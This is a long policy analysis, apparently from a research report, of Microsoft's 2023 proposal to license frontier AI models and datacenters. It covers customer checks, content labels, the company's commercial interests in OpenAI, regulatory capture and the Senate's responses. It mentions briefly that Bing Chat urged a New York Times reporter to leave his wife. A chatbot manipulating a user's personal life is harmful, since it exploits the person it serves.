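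A perfect identity check would have identified the customers whose keys were stolen, not the thieves. Monitoring is more useful against stolen keys, just as a credit card company may notice a stolen card by its unusual spending. If a company in Pennsylvania normally uses its key for office work, the key should attract attention when someone starts using it to produce thousands of celebrity images. Microsoft could investigate this misuse because it ran the model and had records of the requests. If the thieves had stolen the weights instead, they could have made the same images on their own machines without leaving those records.

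The third case is the most difficult for KYC, because Microsoft knew who the customer was. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was using Azure to store huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft had said in May that a review found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the *Guardian*'s report it began a second review, which found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On September 25, Smith announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

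Smith said that Microsoft had relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, and had not looked at the customer's data. Those records were enough to support parts of the story, but Microsoft recognized what they meant only after journalists reported what the customer was using its services for. That was rather late, since the *Guardian* reported that the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article.

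A legal duty to investigate sensitive uses might have made Microsoft ask more questions earlier. An intelligence agency that stores huge amounts of audio is an obvious customer to investigate. But the agency would probably have refused to answer fully, and it is not clear whom Microsoft should then have told. Banks report suspected crimes to their own government, but the Israeli unit had broken Microsoft's terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Israel was also an American ally, so a US regulator might well have done nothing with the report.

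### Privacy

In the third case, Microsoft's promise not to look at a customer's data helped to conceal an enormous invasion of other people's privacy. This also complicates the usual argument of KYC's critics, who fear that cloud companies will look too closely at what their customers do.

The critics still have a good case. A provider would have to collect the home addresses and identification numbers of its customers' owners, and a thief or a foreign government could steal them. Even without the customer's code, records of electricity use and network traffic may reveal something about how a company trains its models that it wants to keep from competitors. Egan and Heim expect strong resistance from industry to anything that seriously affects privacy, citing the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple over unlocking a phone. Customers who care most about confidentiality might move to countries with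 looser rules.

*Governing Through the Cloud* responds by limiting the duty to a few large customers and to information that providers already have. It argues that frontier developers are companies, while laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. In most cases, providers could keep the records and hand them over only in response to a warrant or a suspected violation. The paper distinguishes this from a US rule proposed in 2024 that would have made cloud companies verify all their foreign customers, however small. A government advisory committee had criticized that rule as ineffective and bad for privacy.

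This reply is convincing for training runs but less so for the sensitive uses that Microsoft also wanted to cover. The phishing emails and celebrity images came from people who used little compute, so a threshold that protected small customers' privacy would also have protected those people. A provider can catch such users only by screening what people ask the model to do.

That is easier to justify when the provider runs the model, because it already processes the requests and can filter them automatically. It could keep only the suspicious ones, delete them after a short time, and require a person to review them before closing an account. A provider that rents out chips would have to inspect the customer's code and data. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls such direct access unacceptable, and providers generally promise not to do it. A sensible law would therefore probably require more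 screening from model operators than from datacenter operators, which is closer to the blueprint's foreword than to Smith's September testimony.

### Labels on AI-made content

Under the last part of KY3C, "know your content," Microsoft wanted labels on AI-made audio and video in important cases, and on some real recordings altered with AI. In September, Smith suggested that the law require companies deploying AI systems to add these labels.

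Microsoft's preferred method came from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which it had co-founded with Adobe, the BBC and others. A program that makes an image attaches a cryptographically signed record of the image's origin. If anyone changes the image or the record, the signature no longer matches. Cameras can sign real photographs in the same way. But people can remove the record, sometimes just by taking a screenshot, so an image without one could be real or fake. A watermark hidden in the image is harder to remove but can also fail.

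Smith made an exception for text. When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked whether people had a right to know that content came from "a robot," Smith agreed for audio, video and images but said writing was "a little more complex," because a person might use AI for a first draft and then make it their own. He pointed out that senators don't announce which paragraphs their staff wrote.

Later laws treat text in a similar way. The EU's AI Act requires developers to put machine-readable marks on AI output, including text, and users to disclose deepfakes. People who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must also disclose it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The act set these rules to start on August 2, 2026, although the European Commission later proposed giving systems already on sale more time to add the marks. California's AI Transparency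 Act, which lawmakers postponed to the same date, does not cover text. It requires large AI services to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer users the option of adding a visible label.

Leaving the visible label optional is a weakness in politics, because a campaign that makes a deepfake of its opponent has little reason to label it. A hidden mark might help a journalist identify such a video, but a voter watching it on a phone would need a visible label.

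## Microsoft's interest as OpenAI's compute provider

Microsoft would have had to follow many of the rules it proposed, but it might also have profited from them. By 2023 it had invested in OpenAI and built the supercomputer used to train GPT-4. It also hosted the model, sold access to it, and made applications that used it. Critics suspected that the licenses would protect Microsoft's business at least as much as they protected the public.

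### Microsoft's roles in 2023

The partnership began in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. The following year Microsoft announced the Iowa supercomputer, which ranked among the world's five most powerful publicly known supercomputers. Microsoft wrote in the blueprint that it had built the system "exclusively for use by OpenAI." In January 2023 the companies extended the deal, under which Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services.

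The proposed rules would have affected each of Microsoft's roles differently.

| Microsoft's role | Example | What the proposal would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | A share of OpenAI's profits | No license, but the return would depend on OpenAI getting one |
| Operator of a training site | The Iowa supercomputer | A datacenter license, though the blueprint was inconsistent about sites used only for training |
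| Host | GPT-4 running in Azure datacenters | A datacenter license |
| Seller of access | The Azure OpenAI Service | Customer checks in sensitive cases |
| Application maker | Bing Chat, GitHub Copilot | Existing law, and perhaps a license for the riskiest uses |

The model license, the most demanding one, would have applied mainly to OpenAI as GPT-4's developer. Microsoft would have needed one only if it built a frontier model itself, and at the time it largely left that work to OpenAI. Its main license would have been for datacenters, a business it knew well and in which it had few competitors of its size.

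### How the deal worked

Microsoft still had good reason to care about OpenAI's burden. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered five companies to provide information for a study of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents the staff's findings on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google.

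The staff put Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, based on press reports and company filings. Microsoft was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. OpenAI committed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud. The staff called this arrangement "circular spending" because part of the investor's money comes back to it as revenue.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer agrees to spend $8 billion of it on the investor's cloud. If that computing costs the cloud company $5 billion to provide, its net outlay is:

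$10 billion − $8 billion + $5 billion = $7 billion

The cloud company also owns a stake in the developer, and it keeps the chips. One company in the study found this reassuring, noting internally that it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. The FTC redacted the company's name.

The partnership also gave Microsoft influence and information. Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's board, but gave up the seat in July 2024. Its rights to OpenAI's technology were so broad that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft could continue the work by itself if OpenAI disappeared.

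OpenAI could not easily have left Azure. In July 2019 it agreed to move its services there, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. A license that delayed one of OpenAI's models would therefore have reduced the value of Microsoft's investment, its cloud sales and the appeal of its own products.

### What Microsoft stood to gain

The duty to "know your cloud" would have steered developers of highly capable models toward licensed datacenters. This would have made little difference to OpenAI, whose contract already tied it to Azure. But some developers that might otherwise have chosen a small, unlicensed cloud company would probably have gone to Microsoft.

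The license would also have made it more expensive to compete with Microsoft. Much of the cost of audits, security staff and legal advice is about the same for large and small companies. If a datacenter license cost $50 million a year to maintain, a cloud business with $10 billion in annual sales would spend 0.5 percent of its revenue on it. A business with $200 million in sales would spend 25 percent, and might well leave the market. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it can make a rule profitable even for a company that has to pay to comply.

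Microsoft could also have influenced which models the rules covered. In the blueprint, it offered to share its "specialized knowledge" to help governments define the threshold for a license, and to help them write and enforce the requirements. Governments needed the help because few people outside the leading companies had studied these models closely. But the threshold would determine which of Microsoft's competitors needed a license. A low threshold, for example, would burden developers of open models, who gave away an alternative to what Microsoft sold.

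The requirements could have favored Microsoft without anyone acting in bad faith. If Microsoft's engineers had used Bing Chat's filters to explain the undefined term "safety architecture" to the regulator, the regulator might have adopted something similar as the standard. Microsoft would already have met it, while a competitor with a different but equally safe design would have had to prove that its design was safe.

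### What Microsoft stood to lose

Delay would probably have been the most immediate harm to Microsoft. It launched Bing Chat with GPT-4 in February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI announced the model. A week after the launch, the chatbot urged a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. When Senator Hawley brought this up at the September hearing, Smith replied that only 20,000 people had access at the time and that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Under the proposed system, GPT-4 might have needed a license before those 20,000 people could use it. Microsoft was trying to win search users from Google, so a delay of a few months would have hurt its business.

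Inspections also carried a risk for Microsoft. A regulator that examined its cloud in 2023 might have found the weaknesses that let hackers read US officials' email that summer. The regulator could then have required expensive repairs or made the findings public.

Smith also praised the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which went further than the blueprint on liability. Blumenthal said the framework would make AI companies liable when their products breached privacy, violated civil rights or endangered the public, and that private lawsuits were an important part of enforcement. Microsoft could have faced such lawsuits as both a developer and a deployer of AI.

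The proposal would also have required Microsoft to report some customers and turn others away. Smith told the senators that preventing abuse was "the best reason in the world to lose some business." He said China provided only 1.5 percent of Microsoft's revenue, so this was easier to say about China than about a large customer elsewhere.

The blueprint gave no fees, deadlines or thresholds, so it is hard to say whether the gains would have exceeded these losses. The delay would have hurt Microsoft most while it was ahead of its competitors, whereas the barrier to new competitors would have helped it for as long as the license existed. A company that expected to stay in the market for decades could reasonably have accepted the delay to get the barrier.

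### Checking a competitor's license

The plan would have created a conflict of interest for any datacenter operator that also had a stake in a model developer. Microsoft would have helped the regulator check the licenses and training runs of its customers, some of whom would have been competing with OpenAI.

If a startup wanted to rent thousands of chips from Azure to train a competitor to GPT-4, Microsoft would have to ask what the chips were for and whether the startup had its licenses. Microsoft would learn roughly how large the model was and when training would finish, which OpenAI would want to know. It could also delay the startup by repeatedly asking for more documents, citing caution each time. OpenAI would give Microsoft the same kind of information, but Microsoft would earn more if OpenAI's model came out on time.

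Banks rarely face this problem, because they don't usually compete with the businesses whose accounts they check. Microsoft's comparison with KYC therefore leaves out a major difference between the two industries.

Even without licensing, a cloud company can favor its partner when chips are scarce. FTC staff warned that a cloud company might limit the computing available to its partner's competitors. In 2023 one of the companies they studied, again unnamed, wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs for short periods. The staff did not show that this company had turned startups away to help its partner, and a chip shortage would explain its failure to serve them just as well. But a license check would give a company that did want to favor its partner a respectable-sounding reason to refuse competitors.

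Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became the FTC's chairman days later, supported publishing the facts about the deals but not the staff's warnings about competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he called the section on the deals' implications speculation and argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. Seven months later, the law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance under the Trump administration was still uncertain.

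Ferguson's criticism is reasonable when applied to predictions about the market. But lawmakers can see that Microsoft would have a motive to abuse a license check without proof that it would do so, and the conflict is fairly easy to reduce with safeguards that the blueprint did not include. The regulator could publish a register of licensed developers, so that an operator would only have to look up a name. The operator's compliance team could report large training runs directly to the regulator and be barred from sharing those reports with the operator's sales staff or partners. The regulator could also check whether competitors' applications took longer than the partner's.

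### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument about AI. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Baptists and bootleggers," who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they could sell more. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are AI executives who would profit if the government approved a few companies and shut out startups and open-source developers. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, so he also had an interest in the outcome.

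Companies can capture a regulator without bribing it. A new AI agency would start with few experts, so it would ask the leading companies how to test a model and secure a datacenter. The companies would describe what they already do, and the agency would turn much of it into requirements. Newcomers would then have to copy those practices or pay to show that theirs were as good. Over time, people would move between the agency and the companies, and the agency's staff would find it harder to imagine another way of working. If only a few companies had licenses, the government would also depend on them and hesitate to revoke a license.

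The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in the technology industry, sees the early stages of this in the UK and US governments' AI safety institutes. It writes that companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic set or helped set many of the institutes' safety standards. Those standards were voluntary, so they could not shut anyone out of the market, but they show how much a government may rely on the companies it evaluates.

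Ferguson, from the other side of politics, also warned in a 2024 statement that he quotes in his dissent that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" to AI would further entrench the big technology companies. Kapoor and Narayanan had a similar worry about licensing.

Woodrow Hartzog worried more about rules that are too easy for big companies to meet. He told the September hearing that industry uses audits, assessments and certifications to reduce the law to "box-checking" without changing its business model. He thought certifying a harmful system might only make it look respectable. Microsoft's license could have had both faults if its paperwork cost enough to deter a startup but its tests were easy enough for any large company to pass.

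### Microsoft's replies

The plan would not have forced every developer into Microsoft's cloud, because developers could get licenses for their own datacenters. This would have protected companies such as Google and Meta, which already had datacenters. It would have done little for a startup that could afford to rent chips for three months but not to build a site like the one in Iowa.

Smith warned against a license that only big companies could get, but he proposed no measures to prevent this, such as lower fees for small companies, free government testing or a deadline for the regulator's decision. Without such measures, even a regulator that agreed with him could end up creating a license that only big companies could get.

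A better reply is that Microsoft did not need to ask for licensing. It could have stopped at the White House's voluntary commitments, which were cheaper and which some of its rivals preferred to binding rules. Google could have afforded a license just as easily but put more emphasis on existing regulators, which would be surprising if licensing were simply a gift to large companies.

This reply would be more convincing if Microsoft had been likely to get what it asked for. A company that calls for strict regulation gains a reputation for responsibility immediately, but has to comply only if the rules become law, which was far from certain in 2023. Senator Kennedy told the September hearing that Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed AI bill and would probably take baby steps.

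A selfish motive would not make the proposal bad. Otis's company stood to profit from laws that required elevator brakes, but the brakes worked. Knowing Microsoft's interests is most useful for finding which parts of the plan need safeguards, such as the choice of threshold and the license checks on competitors.

### Evidence about Microsoft's motives

Microsoft's lobbying elsewhere is some of the best evidence, because it shows what the company wanted when a binding law was close. In June 2023, TIME reported that Microsoft and Google had lobbied the European Union to loosen the AI Act's burden on large AI providers. The companies had argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that put a general-purpose model to a high-risk use, rather than on those that built it. In the blueprint, by contrast, Microsoft proposed requiring the builders of the most capable models to get a license.

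This supports the critics, but not conclusively. Microsoft may have changed its mind after seeing what GPT-4 could do. The European rules would also have covered many more models than the few that Microsoft wanted to license.

Research on the industry as a whole suggests that weak rules are the more common worry. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen said that industry influences policy by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. Microsoft's blueprint is a clear case of agenda-setting, since it gave legislators a detailed plan before most of them had one. But the interviews are a record of expert opinion and can't measure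 how much one company changed a particular law.

The AI Now Institute points out that Altman called regulation "essential" before Congress in 2023, and that 15 months later OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the largest developers. The institute takes this as a sign that the industry's earlier support for regulation was superficial. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules to state ones, which is consistent with Altman's testimony but also convenient when no federal law is close to passing. Because the reversal was OpenAI's, it is weaker evidence about Microsoft.

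The public documents from 2023 don't settle whether Microsoft was mainly trying to protect its market or mainly concerned about safety. They are consistent with Microsoft believing in the risks and also recognizing that its preferred solution was good for business. Records of its private meetings with officials would be more revealing. If Microsoft was mainly trying to protect its market, it would probably have asked for a threshold that suited its own products and resisted outside inspection of its cloud. If it was mainly concerned about safety, it would have supported giving the regulator enough money to hire its own experts, even though this would have made Microsoft's advice less valuable.

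### From exclusive partner to competitor

Microsoft's interests have changed greatly since the 2023 proposal. In January 2025, when OpenAI announced its Stargate datacenter project with Oracle and SoftBank, Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI use other companies' datacenters for new capacity, as long as Microsoft had the first chance to provide it. Microsoft gave up that right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose.

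Under the October agreement, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also became free to work alone or with other partners on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most work. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before an expert panel had confirmed that OpenAI had reached it, Microsoft's models would have to stay under a training compute threshold, which the companies said was well above the size of the leading systems of the time.

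A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure.

Microsoft lost its remaining exclusivity in 2026. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the company had given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. By October, OpenAI was bringing its models to Google Cloud, which put them on all three major American clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

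By then, Microsoft was competing directly with OpenAI. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described Microsoft's move into building its own frontier models. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft had started using these models for some features that had relied on OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

The two companies' finances remained closely connected, however. According to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026), Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that year. The debt equaled about three months of that revenue. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an estimate, based on an analysis of Microsoft's filings, that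 OpenAI accounted for around 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue.

| Part of the plan | Effect on Microsoft in 2023 | Effect on Microsoft in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model license | Falls mainly on OpenAI | Also falls on Microsoft if its own models pass the threshold |
| Know your cloud | Favors large clouds, with OpenAI already tied to Azure | Still favors large clouds, but Microsoft shares OpenAI's business with Amazon and Google |
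| License checks by operators | Microsoft checks its partner and its partner's competitors | Microsoft checks companies that are its customers, investments and competitors at once |

A licensing law would therefore cost Microsoft more than it would have in 2023, and would do less to secure its hold on OpenAI. It would also be somewhat easier to enforce. If a regulator had suspended Microsoft's datacenter license in late 2026, many of OpenAI's customers could have moved to Amazon or Google, whereas in 2023 they would have had no other provider.

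Microsoft's conflict of interest in checking licenses has worsened. It has a financial reason to be lenient with OpenAI, which brings in most of Microsoft's AI revenue, and a competitive reason to be strict. A regulator could not be sure how Microsoft would act, so it would have even more reason to check the licenses itself.

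## How senators and other companies responded

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was the closest Microsoft's plan came to winning political backing in Washington. Smith warmly praised it, but it differed from his plan in several ways and would not have licensed datacenters.

### The framework and Microsoft's plan

The framework is only a page long, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The framework would require licenses for companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. An independent body would run the licensing system and could audit applicants.

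Microsoft also wanted developers of models like GPT-4 to be licensed. The senators gave facial recognition as an example of a high-risk model, but Smith wrote in his testimony that models built for a single job, such as recognizing patterns in images, did not need new legislation. He would therefore have left facial recognition to existing law. He didn't mention this conflict, and in person he supported licenses for high-risk uses.

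The senators also wanted to license companies, whereas Smith described something closer to certifying each model. Under the framework, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. A company with good programs might release one model after another without seeking permission each time. The text uses "license" and "register" almost interchangeably, although registration only identifies who is developing models and doesn't let the government refuse permission, as licensing does.

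| Issue | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Microsoft's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license | Developers of models like GPT-4 and of models for high-risk uses | Developers of highly capable models, and datacenter operators |
| Who issues it | An independent oversight body | A new regulator |
| Main conditions for developers | Programs for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting | Notice of large training runs, risk assessment, testing, and monitoring after release |
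| Datacenters | No license | License with conditions on security, customer checks and safety brakes |
| Liability | Enforcement by the oversight body and private lawsuits, with a possible role for state attorneys general | Existing law, applied by agencies and courts |
| Safety brake | Notice that AI is making a decision, and a right to human review | A way to disengage AI that controls critical infrastructure |

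The framework does not mention datacenters or cloud providers. Its closest provision would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. A company could have run a licensed model in any datacenter within the United States. Smith added the datacenter license and KY3C in his response and presented them as ways to advance the senators' goals.

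He also wrote that the framework recognized the need for safety brakes. The framework does use the term, but the senators meant something different by it. They wanted a person whom an AI system had turned down for a loan, for example, to know that AI was involved and to be able to ask a human to review the decision. Microsoft's safety brake was meant for AI that controls systems such as power grids.

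The senators wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue the companies responsible. Smith's written response doesn't mention private lawsuits, but it does discuss Section 230, a 1996 law that largely protects online services from liability for what their users post. The senators wanted Congress to make clear that this protection does not cover AI. Smith wanted Congress to replace Section 230 with "new approaches" that suited AI better, but he did not describe them, so they could have included some other limit on liability.

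Smith also did not address the senators' demand for strong conflict-of-interest rules to keep the industry from capturing the oversight body. He suggested that the body might monitor new technology best "in partnership with licensees." A regulator needs information from the companies it oversees, but the senators' rules were meant to limit this kind of closeness.

### The September 12 hearing

Blumenthal opened the hearing by saying that regulation was certain and the only questions were how soon and what kind. He hoped for legislation by the end of the year. The other senators were mostly friendly to the idea of regulating AI, but the transcript published by the Senate Judiciary Committee contains much less support for Microsoft's plan.

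Hawley, who had co-written the framework, questioned Smith most harshly. He objected that children as young as 13 could use Bing Chat, and asked Smith to raise the minimum age and verify users' ages properly. Smith would not commit to either. He described a plan in South Korea for digital textbooks with an AI tutor, and said he did not want to stop an eighth grader from getting help with algebra. Hawley replied that the chatbot had tried to break up a reporter's marriage.

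Smith argued that Microsoft could learn from real users and fix problems within hours or days. Hawley said he did not want children to be the company's "guinea pig," and asked why parents should trust it. Smith said he wasn't asking for trust and added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation," but Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

Smith's answer was a reasonable defense of licensing, which is supposed to replace trust with evidence. But Microsoft's license probably wouldn't have addressed Hawley's complaint. A model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still say harmful things to a 13-year-old. Microsoft left such harm to existing law, and the law Smith cited, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, mostly governs what companies do with children's data and stops applying when a child turns 13.

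Hawley then asked whether Microsoft was too closely tied to China, where it had about 10,000 employees and a long-established research center in Beijing. He said China had trained facial recognition systems on a database of 10 million faces that Microsoft released in 2016 and later withdrew. Smith said he was not familiar with that and offered to find out. When Hawley urged the company to leave China, Smith replied that General Motors' trade secrets there were safer in an American company's datacenter than in a Chinese company's. Hawley said he would rather General Motors built its cars in the United States.

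Under its licensing plan, Microsoft was asking to be one of the companies that check foreign customers and keep dangerous models away from them. Hawley supported licensing AI developers but plainly doubted Microsoft's judgment about China, so he would probably want the government to make the decisions about sensitive customers itself.

Kennedy, who expected Congress to take "baby steps," had a bill with Senator Brian Schatz that would give people the right to know when AI had produced something they were reading or watching, and who owned the AI. Senator Amy Klobuchar announced that she, Hawley and two colleagues had introduced a bill that day to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Both bills were much easier to explain than a licensing system, and neither needed a new agency.

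Datacenters took up very little of the hearing, which lasted more than two hours. In his opening statement, Smith called for licenses for advanced models and for high-risk uses but did not mention datacenters. They came up later in his answers to Blackburn and Ossoff, in the argument about China, and in a discussion of export controls. No senator asked whether an AI datacenter should need a license. Tiber Creek Group's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary of the hearing, lists topics from children's safety to intellectual property, but not datacenters. The hearing therefore provides almost no evidence about whether senators would have supported the proposed datacenter license.

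### Hartzog and half measures

Woodrow Hartzog criticized the kind of rules that industry usually proposes. In his *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), he described transparency, reducing bias, ethical principles, and giving individuals more control over their data as "half measures." He thought all four were necessary, but warned that lawmakers could adopt them, believe they had solved the problem, and leave companies' business models untouched.

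Hartzog's main example was facial recognition. Lawmakers and companies had asked for transparency, consent and less bias, while companies kept collecting huge numbers of faces from the internet. Making the technology more accurate for everyone also made it more useful to anyone who wanted to track people. Hartzog thought Congress should first ask whether such a system should exist, and wanted to ban several uses, including emotion recognition and predictive policing.

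Everyone at the hearing seemed to agree with Hartzog, perhaps too easily. Smith said in his opening statement that Hartzog was right and that this was no time for half measures. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a half measure would be for something as widespread as AI, Smith said they would have to define it, but that "we can all agree that half measures are not good enough."

Hartzog's written testimony supports licensing as a way to make companies prove that they deserve trust before they enter a market. But he wanted licenses to come with strong liability and with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality toward the people who use AI. A duty of loyalty would forbid a company from serving itself at its users' expense. It might, for instance, stop a company from designing a chatbot to keep a lonely teenager talking so that it could sell more subscriptions, a practice that a test for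 dangerous capabilities would not catch.

By Hartzog's standard, Microsoft's model license was mostly a half measure because Microsoft named no test result that would prevent a release. The senators' framework had the same weakness, since a developer could qualify by maintaining the right programs. Private lawsuits would partly offset this weakness by giving companies a financial reason to care whether the programs worked.

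### Where other companies stood

The day after the hearing, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a private forum with the heads of most of the leading AI companies. Schumer said afterward that when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, everyone in the room raised a hand. But their companies' statements from 2023 show that they had very different kinds of regulation in mind.

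OpenAI's position was closest to Microsoft's. In his written testimony that May, Altman suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level. The next month, in comments to the Commerce Department, OpenAI supported licensing future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. GPT-4, Microsoft's usual example of a model to license, might therefore not have needed a license. OpenAI was also willing to consider requiring a license to create a model, whereas Smith told Ossoff that the license should mostly be for deploying one.

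Google preferred to rely on the regulators that already oversaw each industry. In its comments to the Commerce Department, it proposed a "hub-and-spoke" system in which NIST would provide technical expertise to agencies that knew banking, health care and other fields. It opposed a "Department of AI." Microsoft wanted a similar arrangement for applications, but it also wanted a new regulator for models, which Google would have left out. The weakness of Google's approach is that no banking or health regulator has clear responsibility for a general-purpose model before someone puts it to a particular use.

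IBM opposed licensing most directly. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, testified alongside Altman in May and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the United States needed a new agency, she said the country should build on what it already had. In September, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, urged Congress to support open innovation instead of a licensing regime, but he also said that companies that create and deploy AI should be liable for harm.

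Meta's main concern was openness. In July 2023 it released the weights of Llama 2, a language model that most businesses could use for free, and argued that outside scrutiny would make AI safer. Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta in June with concerns about the leak of an earlier Llama model. A license would have been particularly awkward for Meta because a regulator could not have recalled the weights if it changed its mind after their release.

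Smaller open-source developers worried about the cost of complying with rules written for large companies. That July, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub were among several organizations that asked the European Union to protect open-source development in its AI Act. Microsoft was also Meta's preferred partner for releasing Llama 2 and offered the model on Azure. It therefore had a commercial interest in open models, even while it proposed a license that might have restricted the most capable ones.

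Nvidia wanted the rules to depend on how AI was used. *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023) says that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements," as doctors and pilots already are, and that lighter rules might be enough for the rest. Dally was a little more cautious when he spoke, saying that such services "could" face enhanced licensing "when necessary." Under this approach, an AI system that recommends medical treatment might need a license, but one that controls a building's temperature would not.

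Dally also defined frontier models much more narrowly than Microsoft did. He reserved the term for future models that would vastly exceed anything then available, and thought people already understood the abilities and limits of models such as ChatGPT. He asked for special care with frontier models but did not propose a license for them. He wanted the government to regulate the thousands of startups building foundation models as it would any other business. Both this position and his argument that no country controlled a chokepoint in AI suited Nvidia, which sold chips to many of those startups and wanted to keep selling abroad.

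The companies' positions generally matched their businesses. OpenAI had the leading model, Google already dealt with regulators in many industries, IBM sold open models to businesses, and Meta gave its models away. Microsoft therefore could not claim to speak for the industry, although the companies' interests don't make their arguments wrong. Even BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group to which Microsoft belonged, asked for less. Duball and LaCasse report in *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation* that BSA's Victoria Espinel told another Senate hearing, held at the same time as Smith's, that Congress should require impact assessments and risk management programs, neither of which needs a license.

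### What became of the framework

Blumenthal and Hawley had not turned their framework into a licensing bill by the end of 2023. They had already introduced a bill on one part of it, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, that June. Hawley tried to pass it in December by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but Ted Cruz of Texas objected.

Another group of senators came closer to Microsoft's plan, proposing a model license and much of what Microsoft had wanted from datacenter operators. In April 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published an outline that would have required developers to get a license before releasing a frontier model. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing would have had to vet their customers and report very large purchases or uses. The four and another senator introduced a bill that December to create a review office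 for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, but that Congress ended about two weeks later.

Schumer's Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group had meanwhile taken a different approach. After nine forums with more than 150 experts, it published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2024. Its most prominent recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) observe in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the roadmap does not even contemplate a comprehensive AI law.

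The roadmap did not propose licensing. On model safety, it came closest when it encouraged Senate committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before deployment. It favored applying existing law to AI and filling any gaps, roughly as Google and IBM had asked. It also supported standards for AI in critical infrastructure, though without Microsoft's safety brake. On datacenters, it called for the government to include their energy use in its regular surveys. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, report that IBM's Krishna was among those who praised the roadmap.

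Blumenthal and Hawley returned to frontier models on September 29, 2025, with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. They would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying, including by publishing its weights, would pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

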